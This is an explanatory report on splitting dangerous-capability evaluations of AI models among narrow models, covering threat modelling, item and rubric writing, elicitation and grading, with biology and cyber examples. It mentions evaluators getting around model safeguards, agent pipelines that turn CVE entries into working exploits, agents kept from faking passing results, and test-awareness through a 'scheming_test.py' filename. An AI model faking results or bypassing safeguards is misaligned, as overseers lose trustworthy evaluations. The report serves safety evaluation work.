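# Dividing dangerous-capability evaluations among narrow models: writing questions, eliciting performance and grading answers

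## What are the steps of a dangerous-capability evaluation, and why divide them?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. These evaluations usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems acting autonomously in ways that limit human oversight. AI companies and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute run them on new models. Specialist groups such as SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Massachusetts, supply some of the test materials. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model and how heavily to guard it.

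A dangerous-capability evaluation involves deciding what to test, writing the questions, getting the model to perform as well as it can, and grading the answers. AI models could do much of this work, but a single AI system able to run a biological-weapons evaluation alone might need the same competence that the evaluation is meant to detect. One proposal is to divide the work among narrow models that each do one part. Whether that helps depends on what each part requires.

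### One evaluation from start to finish

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) presents three biology tasks for AI agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps. One of them, Liquid Handling Robot, shows the parts of an evaluation well. The agent writes a Python script for an OpenTrons OT-2, an inexpensive pipetting robot. The script must make the robot join two DNA fragments to a carrier plasmid, a small ring of DNA, using a method called Gibson Assembly. Molecular biologists do this routinely with a commercial kit. The task is a harmless proxy for assembling a hazardous sequence, which would require the same skill.

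| Step | What goes in | What comes out, for the robot task |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Past attempts at harm, expert knowledge of what stops attackers | A pathway: design DNA fragments, get the order past a vendor's screening, assemble the pieces |
| Choice of skill | The pathway | One skill (carrying out a laboratory protocol by robot) and a harmless proxy for it |
| Item and answer key | The proxy, the kit's manual, knowledge of the robot | A prompt, and criteria for a correct script |
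| Elicitation | The prompt, trial runs with models | A final prompt and a set of tools |
| Response | The final prompt and tools, the target model (the model under test) | Ten attempts at a script |
| Grading | The scripts and the criteria | A score for each script, with partial credit |
| Aggregation | The scores, minus refusals | A mean with an error margin |
| Comparison | The mean, plus a human baseline or a threshold | A judgement about how much the result matters |

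The most sensitive material enters at the first step in the table, threat modelling. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* calls this step risk modelling and describes it as tracing specific routes from a capability to real-world harm. According to the paper, detailed versions often draw on secret information about those routes and the people who might take them. The institute also wants domain experts to check that a proxy stands in for the harmful skill. That check is easy to skip, and no later step in the table will reveal a poor proxy.

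The prompt for the robot task lists the hardware and the contents of each well: two DNA fragments at roughly 25 nanograms per microlitre, the plasmid backbone at roughly 100, water, and the kit's reaction mix. It omits the volumes to transfer, which the agent has to work out. The rubric (the written scoring standard) covers those volumes, the choice of reagents and labware, the transfers, the incubation, and whether the code runs.

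Elicitation, the work of getting the target model's best performance, took several rounds. Hints about method in an early prompt raised the scores of earlier models, but later models did better with a plainer prompt. In trial runs, the agents repeatedly searched the web for the kit's manual but couldn't fetch it because of a limit in the web tool. Human test-takers could read the manual online, so Liu and colleagues put a copy in the agents' working environment. Otherwise, the score would have partly reflected the web tool's limit. The AI Security Institute also adjusts model settings, trains models further on the relevant domain and tries to get around safeguards. It uses separate tasks for tuning and scoring, because tuning on the test itself inflates the result.

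Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged a perfect 1.00 over their ten attempts, GPT-5.4 averaged 0.73, and the older Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.51. Nine human experts averaged 0.20. These averages exclude refusals, which has little effect here because only GPT-5.4 refused, and only on a tenth of its samples. On the benchmark's screening task, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every sample, so they have no score. Those refusals are evidence about the models' safeguards, not their ability.

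The gap between 1.00 and 0.20 is not a measure of danger. The nine people were a small group and worked from an older version of the task, and several submissions across the benchmark contained coding errors that may be weak evidence of the person's skill in biology. Liu and colleagues suspect that they did not get the best performance from their human experts. They offer a baseline, not a threshold above which a model counts as dangerous. The AI Security Institute has the more ambitious aim of defining in advance which results would cross a threshold, though it described this goal as still some way off.

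The team also checked the whole chain of steps by running a real robot. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote scripts for a related machine, the OpenTrons Flex, while a human assistant supplied photographs of the deck, stated which wells held what, and pasted error messages back until the code compiled. Sequencing confirmed that all three attempts produced correctly assembled DNA, a higher success rate than in simulation. The team guesses that the model had not always tested its work with the simulator available to it. If so, the automated score was too low because of a fault in the elicitation, not the grading.

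### What a machine can check

Liu and colleagues rank three ways of grading by how many tests they allow an evaluator to run. Full automation comes first because a program scores every answer, so the evaluator can try many models and vary the settings. Grading by another AI model comes second, provided the output suits it and somebody has validated the method. Human scoring comes last, and they advise evaluators who cannot avoid it to write a rubric that leaves the expert as little room for opinion as possible.

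This ranking is by throughput, and the same authors also favour programs for reproducibility. But the tasks a program can grade are not necessarily the ones most worth testing. ABC-Bench has this problem because it is graded automatically, and it lists as its most important limitation that an agent can largely complete the tasks by writing code.

Cybersecurity evaluations are the best suited to automation. The AI Security Institute makes heavy use of "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent has to find a string of text hidden in a target computer system. A program then compares the submitted string with the real one. This is an outcome check, which tests whether the agent got the result without analyzing how.

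Biology is harder to grade because the outcome that matters happens in a laboratory, while the model's answer is usually written advice. For open-ended questions, the institute has language models grade the answers using rubrics written by domain experts, and calibrates their grading against human experts' scores. A good rubric can replace some of the skill the grader would otherwise need. ABC-Bench also proposes questions with rubrics for the first step in a longer chain of tests, where an AI helps to choose a pathogen, because an agent task cannot assess that step.

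Autonomy falls somewhere in between. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Experts reliably agree on the right answer to a crisp task, such as writing the code for an experiment, but reasonable experts may differ on a fuzzy one, such as deciding what a research paper implies. A test of autonomous work can contain both kinds, and the AI Security Institute leaves open whether new agent tests should be small, well-defined tasks or larger, more realistic ones. Evaluators who choose the more realistic tasks will probably be able to grade less of the work automatically.

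### Why divide the work

Experts are scarce, and their work takes time. The human baseline for ABC-Bench's three tasks took 175 person-hours, not counting the time spent writing the tasks. The participants were biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience, and they also needed at least two years of Python experience. The pay was $200 per task, so the main obstacle was probably finding people with both skills and waiting for them, rather than money. The AI Security Institute says its quickest automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. Its most thorough tier, which includes full expert red teaming (specialists probing the model by hand) and sometimes studies of people working with and without AI, can take several weeks. Red teamers usually try each scenario only once.

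These reasons support automating evaluations but not yet dividing them among narrow models, since one capable general agent could relieve the experts just as well, and companies are already moving that way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, finds that AI agents already generate the data and environments for testing models and summarise, filter and analyse the findings. Humans still make the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop.

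Dividing the evaluation is meant to avoid the need for a single agent with dangerous capabilities. An unaided agent can't write a hard question and its answer key without knowing the answer. It can't grade answers without a key unless it can recognise a plan that would work. It may also need to see where a model went wrong and how to correct it in order to bring out the model's full ability. A single agent that did all this for biological weapons might have nearly the capability the test is meant to detect, and the evaluator would then have to guard it.

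The idea of dividing AI work among components predates current dangerous-capability evaluations. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that AI could deliver a full range of superintelligent services without a single general agent that provides them all. Developers could instead combine specialized systems and control what information each one receives. He suggested that dividing broad tasks among components with restricted competencies could help with safety, because information absent from a system's inputs, in both training and use, will be absent from its outputs, however the components encode their messages to each other.

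Drexler also noted that some tasks may need broad, integrated knowledge, which bears directly on evaluation. His example was machine translation, which is a single well-bounded job but improves the more the system knows about everything. He was not writing about dangerous-capability evaluations, so applying his argument to this proposal needs separate evidence. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, even though large language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. That divergence makes it harder to divide the work among narrow models, because a language model trained on a vast body of general text starts out with broad knowledge that someone has to remove or keep out.

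A related argument appears in plans to automate alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* argued that this work needs only "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant domains, and that these should be easier to align than general-purpose ones. It did not cite missing knowledge as a benefit of narrower systems.

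Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute are more specific about what agents can take on early: optimising against a metric, generating evaluation environments and monitoring outputs for misbehaviour. At that stage, humans set the targets and assemble the overall safety assessment. Existing results are consistent with this division. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) limits its claims to tasks that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and warns that its findings may not carry over to open-ended research.

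But even tasks that look well defined require judgement. An agent doing automated red teaming chooses which behaviours to look for, how to build the environment and how to read the transcript. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake. The robot task also required decisions, such as whether to supply the manual and what to do with refusals, and a component assigned only to run the test would have had to make them. Even if each part's results are correct, the overall verdict may be wrong.

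### Three things "narrow" can mean

Proposals to use narrow models conflate three kinds of limit. A component is narrow in function if it is a general model given only one job. It is narrow in knowledge if it lacks wider competence no matter what it is asked to do. It is narrow in access if it is cut off from the rest of the pipeline.

Giving a model a narrow function does not narrow its knowledge. An evaluator could make Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview the grader for the robot task and instruct it only to compare each script with the rubric and return a number. But in Liu and colleagues' results, the same model scored 1.00 at writing such scripts, 0.94 at designing DNA fragments and 0.78 on the screening task, the highest score any model got on that task. With a different instruction, this grader could work on all three steps of the pathway in the threat model. The program that actually grades the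 robot task contains only a few criteria and could not design a DNA fragment under any instruction.

Human organisations already limit access to information. The AI Security Institute divides its staff into groups with named lists, gives each group only the information it needs, and uses code names for companies and testing exercises. These limits don't reduce the expertise of the staff, such as a biologist's knowledge of biology. The equivalent for a model would be to give a grader one answer and one rubric, but not the threat model, the other items or internet access.

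How much protection this gives depends on what the model can infer. Liu and colleagues wrote the prompt for their screening task to conceal its malicious purpose, but frontier models from OpenAI and Anthropic still recognised that the request was dual-use and refused. Drexler also recognised that a system can infer some information beyond what it has received, though only within limits. For example, nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that contained no language. A model that already knows a great deal of biology can infer much more from what it is given.

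The two reasons for dividing the work therefore have different requirements. A component with a narrow function is enough to save expert time. To keep dangerous competence out of the evaluator's hands, the component must either lack the dangerous knowledge or have its access restricted so tightly that the knowledge cannot get out. Giving a general language model a one-line job description provides neither safeguard.

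## Can narrow models write the questions and the answer keys?

The model that writes the items (an evaluation's questions or tasks) need not know the answers, although it looks like the component that most needs dangerous knowledge. The answers can come from a document, an expert, or the way the item writer put the task together. What the item writer must know depends mostly on which of these supplies the answer key, the reference answer for checking a response.

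### Where the answer comes from

Extraction takes the least effort. A model or a program takes questions and answers from existing material, such as examinations, earlier benchmarks or a database of software flaws. It has to read well and needs little other knowledge, but it doesn't check the answers. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes a common shortcut in datasets of vulnerable code, which is to label everything a security patch removed or changed as vulnerable. These labels are often wrong because patches can also change harmless code. Labels assigned by hand can be wrong too, as about half were in the Devign dataset.

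When a model drafts the questions and an expert filters them, the model has to produce plausible questions about the subject, and the expert has to know the answers well enough to throw out the bad ones. This saves writing time for the expert, who still has to read the drafts. In *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), for example, Provatas, Self and colleagues had AI agents write first drafts of biosecurity prompts, which people then reviewed and edited. Experts did more in *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026), a set of biological design tasks, where two computational biologists led the design of the scenarios and used language models only as assistants.

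A writer can also build a task backwards from a known solution. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly, but recovering them from the product may be infeasible, so anyone who can multiply can set a factoring problem that they couldn't solve. Similarly, in cybersecurity, the writer can plant a bug in working software and ask the target model to find it. Planted bugs may be too easy to find, though. Ullah and colleagues mention that the dataset from the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, soon became outdated because it was small and its bugs were simple.

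The last method converts real software flaws into tasks. It starts from the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, a public catalogue that gives each disclosed flaw an identifier, a short description and some links. Ullah and colleagues give the example of sqlparse, a Python library that crashes when a certain input causes endless recursion. Their system, CVE-GENIE, downloads and installs the last affected version, takes a demonstration of the crash from the security advisory, and uses the patch to locate the cause. It then writes an exploit and a program to verify it, and the flaw becomes a task only if the exploit works.

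Building backwards and converting flaws both let a writer set items it could not solve, because the writer has information that the target will not get. It knows where the planted bug is, or it has the patch and the published demonstration. This advantage can be large, as in CVE-Bench, a set of real web-application flaws. *CyberEvolver* (2026) explains that each flaw in the set comes in two forms. In the "one-day" form, the target receives a description of the vulnerability. In the "zero-day" form, it has to discover the vulnerability by interacting with the application. For both forms, the writer only has to reproduce a flaw that somebody else found.

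Extraction offers part of this advantage, because a document can also hold an answer that the writer could not have produced. But extraction provides no way to test that answer, whereas a converted flaw comes with a reference solution that can be run. If the solution doesn't run, the writer can detect that its key is wrong without understanding why.

Such tests are rare in biology. A question-writing model could take a harmless published protocol, introduce a mistake and ask the target model to find it. It would have a record of the step it changed, but it would need some knowledge of biology to confirm that the change makes the protocol fail and that no other step was already faulty. The cloning task described earlier avoids this problem by using a commercial kit, whose manual supplies much of the answer.

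### What the cyber pipelines produce

*CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest working example of dividing question writing among models. It splits the conversion among several agents. The Analyzer reads the CVE entry, searches the web for details, and writes a separate briefing for each later agent. The Generator writes the tests, a reference fix, and a task description in the style of a user's bug report. The Builder sets up the vulnerable software without seeing the tests or the fix, so that it can't fake the expected result.

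A script then checks whether the parts fit together, and an agent's own claim to have finished does not count. Before the fix, the security test must fail, because the flaw is still there, and the functional test must pass, because the software otherwise works. After the fix, both must pass. When a check fails, further agents try to repair the environment or the solution, with at most three retries at the first of these checks. A final agent looks for mock code, superficial tests and leaked answers.

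*NICE* (2026) describes a similar system, in which one agent reproduces the flaw and a separate evaluator checks the result. The table compares the yields.

| Source | Flaws attempted | Accepted | Average cost or time per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ullah and colleagues | 841 | 428 (51%) | $2.77 |
| Luo and colleagues | 454 | 66.2%, after manual validation | 48 minutes, measured on another set of 215 |
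| *NICE* | 110 | 60 (54.5%) | $0.73 and 62 minutes |

Doing this by hand is far slower. Luo and colleagues cite reports of 5 to 24 expert hours per flaw, and Ullah and colleagues cite an effort in which 43 people spent over 3,600 hours reproducing 368 Linux flaws, or about ten hours per flaw. Automated attempts cost so little that an evaluator can afford to discard half of them. The NICE figures work out to about $1.34 per success.

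The yields are not comparable, and none applies to flaws in general. Luo and colleagues chose their 454 flaws with a score that favoured those with public exploits or patches and marked down those needing special hardware or proprietary software. That makes sense for producing tasks in bulk, but it skews the tasks towards flaws whose solutions are already on the internet and may have been in the target model's training data.

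The evidence on quality is good but has gaps. Luo and colleagues rebuilt 215 tasks that security experts had made by hand. The rebuilt tasks' reference fixes passed in the experts' environments 95% of the time, and the experts' fixes passed in the rebuilt environments 96% of the time, after excluding cases where the rebuilt tests were demonstrably stricter. Without such an exclusion, the rebuilt tests detected the flaw in only 55% of the experts' unpatched environments. Luo and colleagues attribute most of these failures to the rebuilt tests being more demanding, for example by checking Windows file paths as well as Unix ones. They also report that 74% of the rebuilt tests were as good as the experts' or better, but an AI agent made that comparison.

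A manual review of 12 tasks that NICE had accepted found no faulty ones, but the sample is very small. If one accepted task in ten were faulty, a random sample of 12 would still contain no faulty ones more than a quarter of the time. *SEC-bench* (2025), an earlier system, also has a verification stage and drops any flaw that its agents cannot reproduce reliably.

Each of these writers has a narrow function, and the Builder also has limited access, but none of them has narrow knowledge. Every agent in CVE-Factory is a session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.5 or a version of Claude Opus. Luo and colleagues hide the tests from the Builder to get honest work out of it, not to limit what it knows about security. They divided the job because it often takes more than 200,000 tokens and overwhelms a single agent. Ullah and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, working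 alone, could not fully reproduce even one flaw. Dividing the work therefore gave the system an ability that its parts lacked on their own, and someone dividing the work for safety would want the opposite.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, on solutions to their generated tasks, and its score on their benchmark of recent flaws rose from 5.3% to 35.8%. In those tasks the agent has to repair a flaw, whereas CVE-GENIE produces a working exploit, which is closer to what both dangerous-capability evaluators and attackers would want.

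Newer systems invent tasks rather than basing them on real flaws. According to *SecProbe* (2026), AutoBaxBuilder writes secure-coding tasks and their tests from scratch. SecProbe generates tasks on demand for a chosen class of weakness, using the target's results so far to decide what to ask next. This avoids the problem of published solutions, but there is no longer any assurance that the flaw once mattered in real software.

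### Autonomy and biology

For tests of autonomous work, the nearest equivalents are systems that turn software repositories into tasks for coding agents. Luo and colleagues review several. SWE-smith and R2E-Gym use agents to explore the code but still need a person to finish setting up the environment. SWE-bench-Live is fully automatic, but only for Python projects with standard configuration files. SWE-Factory handles several programming languages but covers only about a dozen repositories. All of these test software engineering, which an AI system acting on its own would certainly need, but not whether it could acquire money or copy itself to another machine. There is no collection of solved cases comparable to the CVE list that a question writer could convert into tests of those abilities.

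Biosecurity items depend much more on people. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, report on a pilot of 1,010 open-ended prompts about bacterial threats. The prompts have no answer key, so the writers did not have to write down hazardous answers and the dataset is less hazardous to hold. But the graders have to supply the missing knowledge. In the pilot, 15 experts did this, each rating roughly 200 to 400 answers on five scales.

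Extraction is easier to automate in biology, but the extracted items can include near-duplicates. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compiled 200 open-ended queries from three public benchmarks for *FUSE*, a framework for testing chemical and biological misuse. They compared the texts and found 38 near-duplicates, all from one source whose 66 queries fell into 28 distinct groups.

### Defects in model-written items

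Perez and colleagues (2022) popularized automatic question writing in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They used a language model to write thousands of multiple-choice questions about a model's tendencies, such as whether it would seek power, and had crowd workers check a sample. People wrote about a third of the questions in the dataset's section on advanced AI risks, which later allowed a direct comparison with the model-written ones.

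A 2024 reanalysis found that human-written and model-written questions could give opposite results. Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones, although both sets were supposed to measure the same thing. Some model-written questions also had missing answer choices, hints in their wording or wrong answer keys. The human-written questions were not especially good either. A model that graded both sets for quality gave them an average of 7.2 out of 10, compared with 8.1 for the model-written ones. When newer models wrote questions from the same instructions, the average difference in responses fell to two or three percentage points, but only after the researchers gave the models the topics of the human-written questions.

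That history concerns tendencies, and questions about tendencies don't have correct answers the way chemistry questions do. It is also old, since an internal Anthropic model from 2022 wrote the questions. Missing answer choices are now easy to prevent. The 25% and 88% figures are more worrying because each set of questions would have looked reasonable on its own.

*SSP-Bench* (2026), which generates safety and security questions and filters them with a panel of models, distinguishes three requirements for a benchmark. Its items must measure what they should (validity) and tell models apart (discrimination), and a fresh run of the generator must rank the models in the same order (stability). Strength in one does not make up for weakness in another. Someone who doesn't know the subject can calculate discrimination and stability from the models' answers, but can't establish validity that way.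 The power-seeking questions failed on validity.

Cyber items have a similar weakness, because a task may run perfectly and still test the wrong thing. For instance, the target may crash the program through a different bug from the one the writer intended. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) examines all 1,507 tasks of CyberGym, a benchmark built from real flaws, for this fault and for task materials that contradict each other. CVE-Bench's original checks also needed correcting. *CyberEvolver* states that agents' reported success fell by 10% after a correction that blocked one unintended way of passing.

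### Who should write the rubric

Open-ended items need a rubric, and writing one may be harder than writing the question. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,147 pairs of answers to ordinary requests in chat, coding, science and other areas. The pairs were selected so that the worse answer was longer, better formatted or otherwise superficially attractive. For each request, trained annotators wrote a short list of yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers. An AI judge then had to pick the answer that people preferred, using no rubric, a rubric it had written itself or the human rubric.

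| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The seven judges compared in this way did 22 to 28 percentage points better with the human rubric than with their own. A small, old model with a human rubric beat the strongest judge with its own rubric by 13 points. This is encouraging for dividing the work, since it suggests that a modest model can apply a standard it couldn't have written, but discouraging for automating the writing of rubrics.

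More computing power did not help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when Zhang and colleagues had it sample 32 rubrics instead of four. But with human criteria, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% using only two criteria per request. The model-written rubrics recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, depending on the method, and more than half of their criteria matched none of the human ones.

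In one example, a user asked for Java code to convert every possible SQL query into a query for MongoDB, another database. The human-written rubric required the answer to say that covering every case is unrealistic. The model-written rubric required particular software libraries and took "all cases" literally, so it rewarded an answer that falsely claimed to be complete and failed the one that stated this limit. A rubric for hazardous plans could likewise give points for detail and equipment lists to a plan that could never work.

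The gap was widest on safety requests, where judges were right less than 40% of the time with their own rubrics, which is worse than chance, and around 90% of the time with human rubrics. But this result is weaker evidence about dangerous-capability evaluations than it seems, because there were only about 80 such pairs and the criteria that the models omitted were largely about when to refuse. A capability rubric has to reward the correct and complete answer. The science pairs are closer to that, and on them DeepSeek-v3.2 was right 55.6% of the time with rubrics it wrote using one method and 89.2% of the time with human rubrics.

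Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) replied within months in *Support Vector Rubrics*. They argue that models write poor rubrics because the models describe good answers in general, while a judge needs criteria that separate two close candidates. Their system shows a model pairs of answers with the better one marked and asks which criterion tells them apart. It stores the criteria, learns which ones matter for which kind of request, and adds more by concentrating on the pairs it still gets wrong. With these rubrics, the same judge scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 59.0% using rubrics it wrote itself and 83.1% using human ones. On safety pairs it scored 83.8%, compared with 92.5% using human rubrics, but the sample was so small that the gap amounts to about seven pairs.

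Models can produce good rubrics when trained on the right data. Sun and colleagues used about 36,600 pairs of answers in which the better one was already known. Such data is plentiful for everyday requests, but for biological weapons, experts would have to compare thousands of hazardous answers to create it. The evaluator would then possess both those answers and a system trained to tell the good ones from the bad.

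### Measuring difficulty without knowing the subject

Once the items exist, a program can estimate how hard they are with no knowledge of their content. Jin and colleagues do this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that places the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers on one scale. For a four-choice question, the probability that a model answers correctly is

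P = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and c is 0.25, the chance of guessing right. A model whose ability equals the difficulty gets the question right 62.5% of the time, halfway between guessing and certainty.

The difficulty comes from p, the share of the tested models that answered correctly:

b = log((1 − p) / (p − 0.25))

This is the first formula solved for b, treating the group as a single test-taker of ability zero. If 90% answer correctly, b is log(0.10/0.65), or about −1.87. The table gives two more cases, with the chances of a correct answer that the first formula then predicts for a strong model (θ = 2) and a weak one (θ = −2).

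| Share correct, p | Difficulty, b | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | −1.87 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 0.26 |

A program then finds the θ that best fits each model's pattern of right and wrong answers. Ranking the models by θ gave the same order as ranking them by plain accuracy in chemistry, and nearly the same order in biology, but fitting θ also provides an estimate of the error.

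The logarithm in the formula is undefined when p is 0.25 or less, so Jin and colleagues treat such cases as p = 0.251, which gives a difficulty of about 6.6. They had only twelve models, so p changes in steps of a twelfth. A question that four models answer correctly has a difficulty of 2.1, but if only three do, the difficulty rises to 6.6. They calculate that the uncertainty from having so few models adds little to the error in the ability scores.

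A wrong key can also put a question at this end of the scale. If every competent model picks the true answer, the program marks them all wrong, p falls to almost zero, and the question enters the bank at the maximum difficulty. From the numbers alone, it looks exactly like the hardest question in the set. The wrong key has little effect on θ, because the formula gives every model a low probability of answering such a question correctly, but it lowers plain accuracy, especially for the models that know the most.

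### What the FUSE bank contains

Jin and colleagues tested the twelve models on 3,773 four-choice questions, about half in biology and half in chemistry. The questions come from two existing science benchmarks, SciKnowEval and GPQA, and from Chinese college-entrance examinations. Only 304 questions (8%) belong to a hazard-specific category, and only 138 would directly enable or assist something harmful rather than supply background. The rest are general science. Jin and colleagues defend this by pointing out that non-expert attackers lack general science knowledge.

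Even the 304 are milder than you would expect from their label. About 245 concern chemical safety or toxicology, and only about 40 concern biology. Two concern chemical warfare agents, three concern enhancing a pathogen, and none concern delivery, toxin production or obtaining precursor chemicals.

This may not matter if the easy questions predict the results on the hazardous ones. Ranking the models by accuracy on the 304 easy questions gives almost the same order as ranking them on the whole bank, with a correlation of 0.93. General science questions are therefore enough to sort models into broadly weaker and stronger. That would be convenient for an evaluator, since anyone can write and hold such questions.

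But the models range from GPT-3.5-Turbo, of March 2023, to models from the summer of 2026, and almost any two academic tests would rank such a group similarly. Leaving out the three oldest models lowers the correlation to roughly 0.8, based on the published accuracies. The order of the top four models on the full bank nearly reverses on the smaller set of 304, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro moving from fourth to first and GPT-5.5 from first to third. Their scores on the smaller set are 1.3 points apart, well within the margin of error, so the reversal may be chance. Either way, an evaluator can't use the correlation to determine which of today's leading models has more knowledge of hazards.

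A correlation between rankings also doesn't measure the level of knowledge, which a safety threshold depends on. Accuracy was on average 3.8 points lower on the 304 questions than on the full bank. The drops were larger and varied more between models on the 138 most specific questions. Kimi K3 fell from 82.2% to 67.4%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell only from 79.6% to 78.3%. The 304 also include so few biology questions that the result provides very little evidence about biological weapons.

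### What still needs an expert

Somebody has to decide which skills matter to the threat, because the answers from a panel of models can't settle that. The FUSE bank discriminates between models and has a known margin of error, but it has no questions on several steps in its own list of hazards. Liu and colleagues, who made the cloning task, recommend choosing tasks that match the steps of a path to harm, so that together they give evidence about the whole path. That requires a person who knows the path, and perhaps more than one kind of expert, because parts of a biological attack are not biology. Ackerman and colleagues recruited microbiologists, biodefence specialists and people who understand how terrorists and states run covert operations. A model trained narrowly on biology would not write questions about covert operations.

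Ackerman and colleagues also question the usual practice of replacing dangerous pathogens with harmless ones. Less has been published about laboratory work with a controlled pathogen than with a common one, but more about its history as a weapon, so a model's performance on questions about the two may differ in ways that are hard to predict. Choosing a close enough substitute therefore requires comparing the published literature as well as the organisms.

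Outsiders can check such judgements only if they see some of the items. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which describes a private set of 33 questions on bioweapons knowledge, including specific steps towards a weapon. Without a sample question, readers can't tell whether the set tests recall of facts or something harder. Publishing one question would reveal little of a secret test.

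The expert's other job is to catch wrong keys. In cybersecurity much of this can be automated, since a reference solution that doesn't run is clearly wrong, and outsiders can help with the rest. *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of 250 tasks in repairing software flaws, releases 100 of them with reference patches and checking programs so that anyone can report a mistake. Hazardous biology questions can't be published with their answers, so an evaluator has to find the errors in-house. A program can narrow the search to questions where the strongest models all give the same answer and it differs from the key. In each case, either the key is wrong or the models are making the same mistake, and the evaluator needs a person who knows the answer to determine which.

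## Can a weaker model grade hazardous answers?

A grader with an answer key only has to compare two texts, so it doesn't need to be able to recognise a correct answer on its own. If the key to a chemistry question gives a yield of 4.2 grams, somebody who has never studied chemistry can mark "4.2 g" right and "6 g" wrong.

Comparing an answer with the key still takes some skill. The grader has to recognize that 4,200 milligrams is the same answer as 4.2 grams. In a long answer, it has to notice a step that would ruin the result, even one the key doesn't mention, and give credit for a sound method missing from the key. A weak grader should therefore do well when answers can differ from the key in only a few ways, and do worse as the number of ways grows.

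A model that can compare answers but not solve the problems itself is attractive for hazardous subjects because it could grade answers about biological weapons without being able to produce them.

### School examinations with and without the key

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) tested how much the choice of grader matters once there is a rubric. Lin took 24 open-ended questions in eight subjects from Taiwanese national examinations. A frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the exam papers once and extracted each question, along with the official answer and scoring criteria where the examiners had published them. Six cheaper graders then marked the answers: GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, respectively the small and middle models of their families, each at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

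The same six configurations had written the answers, so Lin could compare how effort affects answering with how it affects grading. Lin added a blank answer sheet and a sheet of official answers. Each grader marked all eight sheets three times, producing 3,456 verdicts in total.

Scores depended very little on which model did the grading. Differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, and differences between graders explained 0.2%. The rest came from particular graders treating particular answers differently. Raising GPT-5.6 Luna's effort when answering increased its average score from 79.0% to 93.4%, while raising the graders' effort changed the scores they gave by at most 0.6 points. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, the top models of the two families, gave nearly the same scores as the cheap graders.

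Lin included two extra sheets, one blank and one with the official answers, because graders can agree with each other and all be wrong. The blank sheet got zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers got at least 90% in 285 of 288.

Lin measures agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than differences between graders. At 1 the graders are interchangeable, and at 0 the score depends on who did the grading.

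The correlation also depends on how much the answers vary in quality. Suppose that grading errors have a standard deviation of 0.05 of full marks. If the answers' true scores have a standard deviation of 0.22, the correlation is 0.22² / (0.22² + 0.05²), or 0.95. If the true scores have a standard deviation of only 0.043, the same grading errors reduce the correlation to 0.43. Something similar happened on six questions for which the examiners had published no scoring criteria, where the correlation was 0.466 although the graders disagreed no more than usual. An evaluator comparing several leading models of similar ability could see the same drop even if nothing were wrong with the grader.

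Lin then removed parts of the rubric from twelve of the questions and had the six graders mark the same answers again. The correlation was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer, so removing the criteria made no measurable difference. With neither the criteria nor the official answer, the correlation fell to 0.628 and marks rose by 7.4 points. Reasoning effort also mattered again, as the low-effort graders strayed further from the original marks than the high-effort ones.

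Removing the answer key did more harm when the graders could not work out the answer themselves. On a mathematics question and one civics question, which they could work out, their scores were as spread out without the key as with it. On questions where they relied on the key alone, removing it shrank the spread to about a third. A grader too weak to solve hazardous biology problems would depend almost entirely on the key for every question.

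Lin concludes that nearly all of the rubric's contribution to grading reliability comes from the official answer. But the experiment did not include graders who had the criteria without the answer, and good criteria alone might have preserved much of that reliability. This situation is common in biosecurity, where open-ended prompts often come with general criteria but no answer key, as in Ackerman and colleagues' pilot on bacterial threats.

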